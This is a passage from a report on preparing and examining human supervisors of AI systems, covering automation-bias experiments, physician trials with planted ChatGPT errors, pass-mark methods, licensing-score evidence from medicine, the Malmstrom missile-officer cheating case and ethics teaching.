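*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation with 88 engineering students. The students first had to pass a test of finding and fixing faults without the aid, and all were warned to cross-check its diagnoses. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had already received one followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses (20.4%).

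The early failure happened during the work itself, so the experiment supports planting occasional errors in a supervisor's normal workload as much as it supports a better course. A hospital that tried this would need to remove each planted error before it affected a patient's treatment.

Five of the 11 students who followed the bad advice had opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. An employer relying on a log of mouse clicks would have concluded that all five had checked the advice properly.

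The experiments suggest that practice works better than a lecture, though none compared the two directly. Bahner's warned group heard only that the aid might fail, while Skitka's students had a fuller lesson on bias. A lecture is cheaper, and Skitka's reduced commission errors. But only practice reduced omission errors, which are especially dangerous because nothing alerts anyone to them. It would make sense for a course to explain both errors briefly and spend most of its time on simulated failures. The experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts, because the researchers tested students within hours of the lesson or the failure.

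### Physicians with AI training

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 working physicians using a modern AI system in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), which reproduces the trial's registry entry.

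The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound suggestions, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes on its own.

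The trial showed that automation bias can survive 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether untrained physicians would have done much worse or about the same. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups flawed advice. Adding a group without ChatGPT would also show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

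Two other recent trials by researchers in Pakistan also cannot isolate the effect of AI training, because all their participants had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, enrolled 72 to test a behavioural nudge, which is a prompt or change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices.

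A course could make supervision worse if it raised people's confidence more than their skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, provides some indirect evidence for this concern. Using AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and reduced that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seemed to know that the AI had changed their answers, but could not reliably tell whether it had improved them.

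The study compared students' answers with and without AI, so it does not show that AI literacy causes overconfidence. But it gives employers a reason not to rely on supervisors' own accounts of how well they handle AI. An examining body could easily check for overconfidence by asking candidates how certain they are about each case, before and after the course. If they became more certain but caught no more errors, the course would have done harm.

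### Testing whether supervisors catch errors

An employer can prove much more easily that staff attended a course than that the course worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with performance tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the employer has told overseers about automation bias, whether their training was adequate and whether the system has a stop button. In a performance test, assessors would record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set time detected its bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode it correctly.

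The argument for performance tests is that an organisation can satisfy a checklist even if nobody there can catch an error. Bauer (2026) makes a similar argument about training records in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Outsiders can see that a company assigned someone to oversee a system and trained them, but Bauer calls this procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override the system. He adds that this ability decays when the system performs well.

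Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, and his paper is a mathematical model of contract penalties, not a study of overseers. But the Berlin experiments support him on this point. Every student in Bahner's study would have had a record of being trained and warned, yet most of those who had not practised on failures missed the first failure. A training record does prove that the employer delivered the course, which is useful if some employers would otherwise skip it.

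The EU AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias does not resolve the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias is caused by the overseer's motivation and the deployer's organisation as well as the provider's design. A regulator would also struggle to prove that bias had occurred, since for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

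Performance tests also have serious difficulties. *How to Test for Compliance* notes that they require specialists to design and interpret experiments, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is unclear how often to repeat a test, since an update to the system or a change of staff could make the old result irrelevant. Some harms have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, an overseer of hiring software might have to judge fairness, which has several definitions, and no decision can satisfy all of them.

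Another difficulty is that a reliable test needs many planted errors. Suppose a test has ten and the pass mark is eight. A supervisor who catches 90% of errors on average has a 93% chance of passing, but one who catches only 70% still has a 38% chance. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 40, the chances are 99% and 8%, which separates the two much better. But if the system errs in 6% of cases, a test with 50 errors needs more than 800 cases, or about 14 hours at a minute each.

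Examiners could shorten the test by making errors more common, but candidates would soon notice and check more carefully than they do at work. They might check more carefully anyway because they know it is a test. Planting errors in ordinary work avoids much of this problem and spreads the 800 cases over several days or weeks. An employer could do that more easily than an outside examiner, but would have an interest in reporting good results.

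*How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining checklists with performance tests, using the tests where a checklist gives an unclear answer. This would save small businesses some of the cost. For critical systems, though, a checklist will nearly always be unclear about whether the supervisor can catch errors, which is the most important point, because a tick beside "adequate training" does not establish it. Nuclear reactor operators already take simulator tests, which is a precedent for paying more to test this ability directly.

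### Systems that act faster or know more than their supervisors

These tests depend on the assumption that a well-prepared person could catch the error. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective human oversight may be impossible in some situations. A course and an examination would then be pointless, or even harmful, because the certificate would reassure people who should be worried.

Some events happen too fast for a supervisor to prevent, however well they did in an examination. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a remote operator who needs two seconds to understand a camera image cannot prevent a collision ten metres ahead. Under German law, preventing such collisions does not depend on the operator.

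But supervisors also do work that leaves time to think. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which people examine a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it. The manager of thousands of software agents, for example, has to decide how much finished work to sample.

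A course could improve that decision. If 1% of tasks contain a certain fault, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including it. If 0.1% of tasks contain it, the chance falls to 18%. A manager who did not know this might inspect 200 tasks, find nothing wrong and conclude that the agents were safe. A written examination can test this kind of knowledge quite well.

Some supervisors take control of a machine only when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) observed that when an operator has to take manual control of an industrial plant, something is probably already wrong with the process, and controlling it will require unusual actions. She argued that such an operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. An examination could test for this skill, but employers would have to reduce the workload themselves.

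A system is harder to supervise when it detects patterns its supervisor can't. In Skitka's flight experiments and the Berlin spacecraft simulations, people could always find the right answer if they looked in the right place and understood what they saw. A radiologist can similarly check software's findings against the original scan. But if software predicts heart disease from a pattern that no cardiologist can see, the cardiologist has nothing reliable to check the prediction against. The gains from training in those experiments may not carry over to this kind of supervision at all.

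Sometimes people find out the right answer later, for example when further tests confirm or rule out the disease. The cardiologist could then learn which patients the software tends to get wrong, and a course could teach that to others. If no one ever finds out the right answer, a course can do little more than teach people when to get a second opinion or decide without the software.

An examining body could test whether a supervisory job is feasible before examining anyone for it. It could plant errors in the system's output and ask experienced, well-trained people to find them, with the same screen and time per case they would have at work. If even the best of them missed most of the errors, the deployer would have to slow the system down, restrict its use or add an automatic safeguard, because a harder examination would not help.

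## How a graded examination works, and what a score predicts

An examining body for AI supervisors would have to decide what to ask, how to mark the answers and where to set the pass mark. Testing specialists have standard methods for all three. It is harder to find out whether the people who pass do better work than the people who fail would have done.

### From the job to the pass mark

Examiners usually start with a job analysis. They ask people who do the work to list their tasks and say how often each comes up and how much harm a mistake could cause. For the nurse who oversees emergency-queue software, one task would be looking for patients the software has ranked too low. She might find one only twice a month, but missing that patient could be fatal, so the task deserves more marks than something she does every hour.

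The syllabus lists the knowledge and skills that the tasks require, and the share of the marks for each. Writers then draft questions, and examiners try them out on volunteers, as ISC2 plans to do for its AI security examination. If strong candidates get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the examiners drop the question because its wording is probably ambiguous.

Canada's licensing examinations for doctors in the 1990s show how extensive a graded examination can be. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, describes a written examination with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems. The problems asked only about decisions where a doctor's mistake could affect the patient. A separate clinical skills examination had 20 cases. In many of them, the candidate spent 5 or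 10 minutes with someone trained to play a patient while a physician filled in a checklist.

Many examining bodies set the pass mark using the Angoff method. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of those chances. If the estimates for a five-question examination are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%.

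Nobody can score 3.5 on five one-mark questions, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. If the panel's estimates are right and the answers are independent of each other, the barely competent candidate has about a 52% chance of getting four or more. Lowering the pass mark to three would raise that to 85%. A longer examination would barely change the odds for borderline candidates, who always have roughly an even chance of passing, but it would make mistakes about everyone else much rarer.

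The Canadian written examination used a variant of the older Nedelsky method, which suits multiple-choice questions. Judges cross out the answers that a barely competent candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. If a question has five options and the judges cross out three, the candidate's chance of answering correctly is one in two.

The Angoff and Nedelsky methods tie the pass mark to a standard of competence, unlike a rule such as "fail the bottom fifth", which would fail a fifth of even an excellent group. A fixed pass mark, such as the 70% required of American drone pilots, represents the same standard only if the questions stay equally hard. But both methods still depend on judgement. If a second panel thought each of the five questions was slightly harder and lowered every estimate by 0.1, the pass mark would drop to 3 out of 5.

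Senior doctors have worked with many junior ones and have a fair idea of what "just competent" looks like. Few people have watched enough AI supervisors at work to judge them this way, so the first panels would be partly guessing. They could guess better if they first saw how real supervisors did on the same questions.

### How many unfit people get through

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 candidates, 200 are unfit to supervise. An examination passes 90% of the fit candidates and 40% of the unfit ones, so 720 fit and 80 unfit people pass. Of those 800, 10% are unfit, compared with 20% of all candidates. The examination also rejects 80 people who would have done the job well.

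Now suppose the examiners raise the pass mark, so that 70% of the fit candidates pass and 15% of the unfit ones.

| | Fit people who pass | Fit people rejected | Unfit people who pass | Unfit share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 800 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| First pass mark | 720 | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| Stricter pass mark | 560 | 240 | 30 | 5% |

The first pass mark excludes 120 unfit people and 80 fit ones. Raising it excludes only 50 more unfit people but another 160 fit ones, which is a much worse trade-off. The higher mark could still be justified for a system that can kill people. But if employers had 700 posts to fill, it would leave 110 of them empty.

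The result also depends on how common unfit candidates are. If only 20 of the 1,000 were unfit, the first pass mark would keep out 12 of them and reject 98 fit people. Unfit candidates might well be this rare among radiologists, whose profession has already screened them several times.

Retakes can undo much of the screening. If everyone may sit the examination three times, and each attempt is independent, 78% of the unfit candidates eventually pass. The 956 people who pass would include 157 unfit ones, or about 16%, which is not far below the 20% with no examination. Retakes do less damage if people study between attempts and become fit. An examining body that allows unlimited attempts should check that candidates are learning and not just getting lucky.

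### Scores, complaints and deaths in medicine

These percentages are invented. Real ones would require evidence of predictive validity, which nobody appears to have collected for AI supervisors. The best data come from medicine, where examining bodies keep scores for decades and regulators and hospitals record what goes wrong.

In 2007, Tamblyn and colleagues reported on 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against them, and regulators had investigated and upheld 696. Doctors who scored in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the top quarter. After adjusting for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the researchers found that the bottom quarter's rate was 52% higher.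 The two middle quarters hardly differed from the top.

Unsurprisingly, a score for talking to patients predicts complaints from patients. The comparison between kinds of written question is more useful to someone designing an AI examination. On the clinical problems, a score two standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between a strong candidate and a rather weak one, was associated with 51% more upheld complaints. On the multiple-choice questions, the same drop was associated with 25% more. For complaints about quality of care, the increases were 77% and 29%, though the 29% could have been due to chance.

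The multiple-choice section was nevertheless more reliable, meaning that it ranked the same people more consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reliability was 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the clinical problems. An examination can therefore be very consistent in measuring something that matters less to patients. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the clinical problems predicted better because their writers chose to test the steps where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes. An examination for AI supervisors could likewise put questions about which of five outputs to hold back, for instance, ahead of questions about what a neural network is.

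The effects are modest, though. The researchers attributed 10% of the upheld complaints, or about 70, to the higher complaint rate among the 853 doctors in the bottom quarter for communication. If the examiners had barred all 853 and equally busy doctors with average scores had replaced them, there would have been about one fewer upheld complaint for every 12 doctors barred. A doctor's field mattered more than the score. Surgeons had 2.4 times the complaint rate of doctors in medical specialties.

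Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a charming doctor may get few even after making mistakes. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) examined deaths instead. It covered 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure, under 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad. Each extra standard deviation on a written American licensing examination, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death in hospital, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

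Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, found something similar using data from a later Pennsylvania study, which covered 150,907 patients and included doctors trained both in America and abroad. Each extra standard deviation in a doctor's licensing examination scores was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying. About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is between one and two deaths per 1,000 patients, which is large across a health system even though it is small for any one doctor.

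Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, while differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. The model did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so some of the hospitals' 12% may reflect sicker patients. Even so, the figures suggest that the hospital matters at least as much as the doctor. If AI supervision is similar, an examination can influence only the smaller source of variation, the differences between individual supervisors.

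Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital, which removes much of the distortion caused by some hospitals having sicker patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the gap is about three deaths per 1,000 stays. By 30 days, the relative difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%. Patients of the top-quarter doctors were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

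The programmes that trained these doctors had also rated them, but those ratings predicted none of the outcomes. This is a strong argument for examinations, because the obvious alternative is to ask a candidate's boss. The lead author works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the examination, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The 2025 Pennsylvania analysis was also done by insiders, researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which manages the licensing scores. The results agree, but more studies by people with no stake in the examinations would be useful.

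Ratings also have some predictive value. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, followed 9,340 doctors and found that those with low ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. Written examinations seem to detect gaps in knowledge, while colleagues' ratings seem to reflect how someone behaves. An AI supervisor who knows the system well but gives in to every impatient manager would probably do better on the examination than in the ratings.

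None of these studies shows that the knowledge tested in the examination saved patients. Doctors with high scores may also be more careful, or have had better teachers. A score that only correlates with carefulness can still be used to screen for careful people, but teaching the syllabus might raise a careless supervisor's score without making them more careful.

Knowledge may also affect how much people gain from good equipment. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), a study of 1,301 American doctors, found that better-organised practices gave better care only if the doctor had scored well on the board's renewal examination. Similarly, a hospital that buys a clearer display for its AI software may need someone who knows what to look for on it.

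### Why these studies don't settle the pass mark

The medical data don't show that a higher pass mark would save lives, because nearly all the doctors in these studies had passed. Regulators bar people who fail from treating patients, so researchers can't see how they would have done.

Data on people who passed an examination don't show how people who failed would have performed. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and AI supervisors who scored 90 miss 10% of serious errors while those who scored 70 miss 14%. If the trend continued below the pass mark, people who scored 60 would miss 16%. But they might miss 40%, if people below some level cannot follow what the system is doing, or 14%, like those who just passed. The data fit all three possibilities, which would justify very different pass marks.

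Examiners can't set a pass mark from the slope alone, even if safety keeps rising steadily with score. Supervisors who scored 80 would be safer than those who scored 70, but the same reasoning would support raising the pass mark until almost nobody passed. To choose a pass mark, examiners have to compare a mediocre supervisor with the realistic alternative, which may be an unfilled post or a colleague with twice as many cases to check.

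Tamblyn and colleagues looked for a score below which complaints became much more common. They found none for communication, where complaints declined steadily as scores rose. For the clinical problems, complaints became more frequent as scores fell from 600 to 450, with no clear pattern outside that range. But the average score was 525, so a pass mark of 600 would have excluded most of the doctors in the study. Fifty-two doctors had never passed the clinical skills examination but practised anyway, because the rules were changing at the time. Ideally, the study would compare them with doctors who had passed, but there were far too few of them.

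AI supervision offers a better opportunity to test what a score predicts, because thousands of people already do the work without having passed an examination. Before any requirement took effect, an examining body could give working supervisors a draft examination and withhold the scores from their employers. The employers could then plant errors in the supervisors' normal workload for several months and record who caught them. Low scorers would still be at work, so the results would show how people below any possible pass mark perform. Volunteers may be better than average, and people don't revise for a test that doesn't count, but the examiners would still have far better evidence than a panel's guesses.

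### Renewing the credential

A credential can go out of date. In 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) replaced lifetime certificates with ones that doctors had to renew every ten years. Doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them, which created a natural experiment comparing doctors who had to renew with doctors who did not.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive* (2014) compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The researchers counted hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. Annual admissions per 1,000 patients rose from 37.9 before the deadline to 61.8 afterwards for doctors who had to renew, and from 37.0 to 61.4 for the others. After adjustment, the requirement made no measurable difference to these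 admissions, but annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to renew.

*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, compared 71 doctors who had to renew their board certification with 34 who did not have to, at four US veterans' hospitals. It found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as blood-pressure control in patients with diabetes. Hayes said in MDedge that this raised questions about whether renewal was improving care, at least in those hospitals.

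With only 105 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. For one heart drug, the results were consistent with anything from about half the odds of proper use to nearly double. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) includes an interview in which one of the larger study's authors said that its results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality. The fairest conclusion is that renewal every ten years had no large detectable benefit among doctors who were treating patients every day.

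ABIM has since introduced an alternative that spreads the renewal examination over five years. Doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months with reference books open, and learn at once whether they were right. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took part. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. These deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors began answering questions, so the scores identified doctors who were already better and do not show that the programme improved anyone.

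The 2014 studies do not show that AI supervisors can go without renewal, because a supervisor's knowledge can go out of date faster than a doctor's. The human heart works as it did ten years ago, and doctors learn about new treatments from colleagues and journals. An update can change the software a supervisor oversees overnight and give it different weaknesses. The law also changes: the EU rewrote the AI literacy duty in Article 4 less than 18 months after it first applied, so an examination answer about the duty that was correct in the spring of 2026 was wrong by August.

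Different parts of the syllabus would need renewing at different intervals. Material on automation bias, sampling arithmetic and checking a source before accepting an answer changes slowly, and Skitka's flight experiments from the 1990s are still worth teaching. Legal duties probably need a yearly check. Knowledge of a particular product may need replacing whenever the product changes significantly, which could be several times a year.

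An examining body could reasonably test the slow-changing part about every five years. The fast-changing part is better suited to short tests that employers give after each major update and an outside body audits. If a central body tried to examine every product, and took a year to analyse the job, write the questions and try them out, many questions would cover software that hospitals had already replaced.

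### The missile officers at Malmstrom

An examination also stops predicting anything if candidates get hold of the answers. The best-known recent case involves nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In early 2014 the base had about 190 of these officers and three squadrons with 50 missiles each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). The officers took monthly proficiency tests, including one on emergency war orders, the messages that tell crews where to aim the missiles and when to launch them.

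Garamone reported in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* (January 2014) that Air Force investigators looking into illegal drugs found that an officer at Malmstrom had sent test answers to 16 others. Officials then questioned the base's whole crew force, and 17 more officers admitted that they had at least known about the cheating. None of the 34 had reported it. The Air Force took them off missile duty and suspended their security clearances.

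The number grew to 92 and finally to 100. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) describes how four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed the librarians, shared answers by text message. One text included a photograph of a classified answer. Officials first thought the cheating took place in August and September 2013, but investigators traced it back to November 2011. In those two years of repeated testing, no one had detected it from the tests themselves.

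Investigators cleared nine of the 100. The other 91 were nearly half the launch officers at the base, although some had only known about the cheating and kept quiet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*, their punishments would range from letters of counselling to courts-martial. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. None of these nine commanders had taken part in the cheating, but investigators concluded that they had failed as leaders. Investigators also interviewed officers at the country's two other missile bases and found no sign of cheating there.

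The evidence that the officers cheated because they didn't know their jobs is weak. When the Air Force ordered every launch officer at all three bases to take a new test at short notice, 97 of the first 100 passed, which matched the usual rate. This suggests that most officers could have passed honestly, although they may have revised hard once the scandal broke, and the figure does not separate Malmstrom from the other bases.

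Their commanders, however, expected scores of 100%, so the official pass mark no longer mattered in practice. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, which summarises the final report, describes senior commanders who demanded perfect scores and tacitly tolerated people who bent the rules to get them. In Lyle's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, similarly described leaders who micromanaged their crews and tested them relentlessly in the hope of eliminating all human error.

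This was worse because the unit that ran the monthly tests belonged to the same operations group as the squadrons taking them, and one commander was responsible for both. *Taking Bold Action*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that investigators found the separation between training and evaluation had been "lost". A hospital that examined its own AI supervisors and published the results to reassure patients would be in much the same position.

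*Air Force addresses aspects of cheating scandal* (Garamone) reports that Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said extra invigilators would have been enough if cheating were the only concern, but that she cared about much more than that. The Air Force decided to give less weight to perfect classroom scores and more to watching crews perform in the field. It also planned to borrow from its pilots a short monthly test of the steps that a crew must remember under any amount of stress, and a master file of questions that it would hand out openly.

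Giving people the questions after a cheating scandal makes sense if the file contains everything a crew needs to know, because then learning the answers means learning the job. It fails when the questions only sample a wider subject, as in most examinations. Suppose a candidate knows 60% of an AI syllabus and the pass mark is 70%. On a fair 50-question paper, he should score about 30 and fail. If his tutor has taught him the answers to 20 of those questions, he should score about 38, or 76%, and pass, though he still knows little more than 60% of the subject.

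Commercial course providers teach to the test, without any dishonesty, by studying past papers and concentrating on what comes up. If an AI examination always uses the same few examples of failing software, courses will teach those examples, and supervisors will learn to recognise them without learning to spot a new kind of failure. Examiners can reduce the problem by retiring questions quickly and using unpublished cases, but they then need many more questions and have to keep each new paper as hard as the last.

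### Examinations that AI systems can pass

A candidate taking an AI examination at home could cheat with only a chatbot, whereas the officers at Malmstrom needed colleagues who had the answers. Current AI systems can pass written professional examinations in fields such as law and medicine, and they would easily pass an introductory one on AI. The AI Driver's Licence would be especially vulnerable to this kind of cheating if its examination were online, as would any scheme modelled on ABIM's quarterly open-book questions.

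For some jobs, it is reasonable to let candidates use a chatbot in the examination, as engineers may use calculators in theirs, because supervisors can use one at work too. But employers need an AI supervisor for the cases in which a machine is wrong. Someone who passed by copying a machine's answers has shown that they can get those answers, which an employer could do without them.

The most direct way to prevent cheating is to make candidates sit the examination in a supervised room without their phones. This works against both chatbots and text messages, but it costs more and some candidates will have to travel. It doesn't prevent teaching to the test, and someone with a good memory can still pass without being able to apply the material.

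An oral examination tests understanding better, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. A candidate can memorise that a scan-reading program misses small tumours, but will find it harder to bluff when asked what the radiologist should do if the program suddenly finds twice as many after an update. However, marks depend on who asks the questions. Two examiners marking independently would help, but with 45-minute examinations, 1,000 candidates would take 1,500 hours of examiners' time.

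A practical test gives the candidate a working system with planted errors. Examiners could let candidates use an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong, so that anyone who accepted all its suggestions would fail. Physicians in the Pakistani trial who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT were in effect taking such a test, and they scored lower.

Practical tests need enough cases to be fair. The Canadian examination originally assessed communication in three or four of its 20 cases, and the reliability of the communication score averaged 0.41. Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that sound pass-or-fail decisions need about 10 to 14 cases, and the Canadian examiners had already increased the number that assessed communication. A standard formula suggests that 12 cases would raise the reliability to about 0.7.

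The expense of a practical test is easier to justify when compared with raising the written pass mark. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the stricter written examination passed 560 fit people and 30 unfit ones. Suppose the examiners instead keep the original pass mark and give a practical test to everyone who passes. If that test also passes 90% of the fit and 40% of the unfit, 648 fit people and 32 unfit ones pass both. Employers have 88 more fit supervisors than under the stricter written examination, and the public has almost the same protection.

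This works only if the two tests give wrong results for different people. The Canadian data give some reason to expect this, since doctors' communication and written scores had a correlation of only 0.14. A practical test that only repeated the written questions on a screen would add much less.

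## Whether ethics can be taught and examined

The planted errors and practical tests described above check whether supervisors can catch a machine's mistakes. The full scheme would also examine supervisors in ethics, because some failures happen when people notice a problem and let it pass. It is harder to show that a course can prevent this, or that an examination can identify the people likely to do it.

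### Four things a course might change

Suppose a benefits officer reviews claims that an AI system has refused. The office's rules let her hold any refusal for a full check. One week, the system refuses claims from several people who missed an interview because they were in hospital.

An ethics course could help her in four ways. It could teach her the rule about holding refusals. It could help her recognise that these refusals are unfair, even though they look like ordinary missed appointments on her screen. It could improve her reasoning about whether to hold only the hospital cases or every refusal for a missed interview. And it could make her more likely to hold them when her manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday.

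An examination can easily test whether a candidate knows the rules. Testing whether she can recognise an ethical problem is harder, because she knows that a question on an ethics paper will contain one. Examiners could avoid this by giving her 20 case files, most of them with nothing wrong, and asking which need action. They can test her reasoning through written answers or an oral examination.

An examination can test only what candidates say they would do, not their conduct. An officer who has never defied a manager can write a good answer about defying one. Evidence about conduct has to come from records of what people do at work, such as the complaints that Canadian regulators upheld against doctors.

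Courses in the responsible conduct of research, which teach scientists about topics such as faked data and the treatment of volunteers, also have mixed aims. In *Aligning Objectives and Assessment in Responsible Conduct of Research Instruction*, Antes and DuBois list eight objectives that at least 80% of a panel strongly supported. They include knowing where to find the regulations, becoming more sensitive to ethical problems, and appreciating why responsible conduct matters. Appreciation would be hard to test, because every candidate knows which attitude the examiner hopes to see.

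### What ethics courses have achieved

Much of the research on ethics teaching concerns scientists. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations and found that the courses had a modest benefit overall. The more successful courses were interactive seminars, separate from the rest of the curriculum, in which people worked through cases and practised making realistic decisions. The size of the benefit also depended on what the evaluators measured, such as sensitivity to ethical problems or the quality of decisions about them.

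Researchers usually express the benefits of ethics training in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Across studies, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations for courses based on general discussion and 0.37 for courses that taught people to follow norms. The larger effect would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 64% of it. Both approaches are common, but both were considerably less effective than the best alternatives. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve supervisors' decisions by having them learn a code of conduct.

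Business ethics courses have done worse. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that they had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, awareness or behaviour.

Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) evaluated existing research-conduct courses by assessing the decisions that people made about ethical problems and how they reached them. They concluded that existing courses might not work as intended and might even do harm. They suggested that students might become overconfident about handling ethical problems, put too much emphasis on how ethical they were, or focus too much on avoiding such problems. A benefits officer who had learned mainly to avoid trouble might stop looking closely at refusals, because she would have to act on anything she found.

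The teaching method seems to matter. When another group of researchers taught the subject through team-based learning, students' decisions became somewhat more ethical, and most of the harmful effects of other courses on their social responses disappeared. An AI course could use this method by having small groups of supervisors argue over a case before the tutor offers a view.

*Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of 75 results from 30 studies, suggests that a course can't serve every aim equally well. People gained more knowledge when they discussed ethical standards and applied them, but for other outcomes, the successful courses tended not to cover ethical standards at all. Overall, the most effective courses got people emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. If an examination mainly tests standards, course providers have a strong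 incentive to teach them, which may do little for supervisors' judgement.

Researchers also disagree about whether ethics should have its own course. The 2009 meta-analysis favoured separate seminars, but a later comparison found them no better than ethics lessons embedded in other courses. In that comparison, both formats increased moral courage and confidence in dealing with moral problems, but neither improved moral judgement or knowledge of the rules. Antes, Wang and colleagues worried about this combination of more confidence without better judgement.

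In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) criticises engineering schools for confining ethics to separate modules, and makes ethical governance one of five competencies for engineers who supervise AI agents. The paper proposes a framework but has no new data on whether integrating ethics into other teaching works better than teaching it separately. A course for AI supervisors could combine the two approaches fairly cheaply, by holding a short ethics seminar and then including a few unfair outputs among the technical faults that supervisors practise catching.

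### From better answers to better conduct

Many evaluations of ethics teaching measure what people know or how they answer questions soon after a course, and some have no comparison group. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of teaching medical ethics and accepted studies that only tested people before and after a course. Doctors' scores in such a study may rise because the course helped, because the doctors learned from their patients in the meantime, or because they had seen the test before.

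A better study would randomly assign some people to an ethics class and then observe their behavior when no one was marking them. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* reports that Schwitzgebel and colleagues did this twice with classes on animal ethics, and both times students who took the class ate less meat at a local restaurant. The second trial directly repeated the first, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

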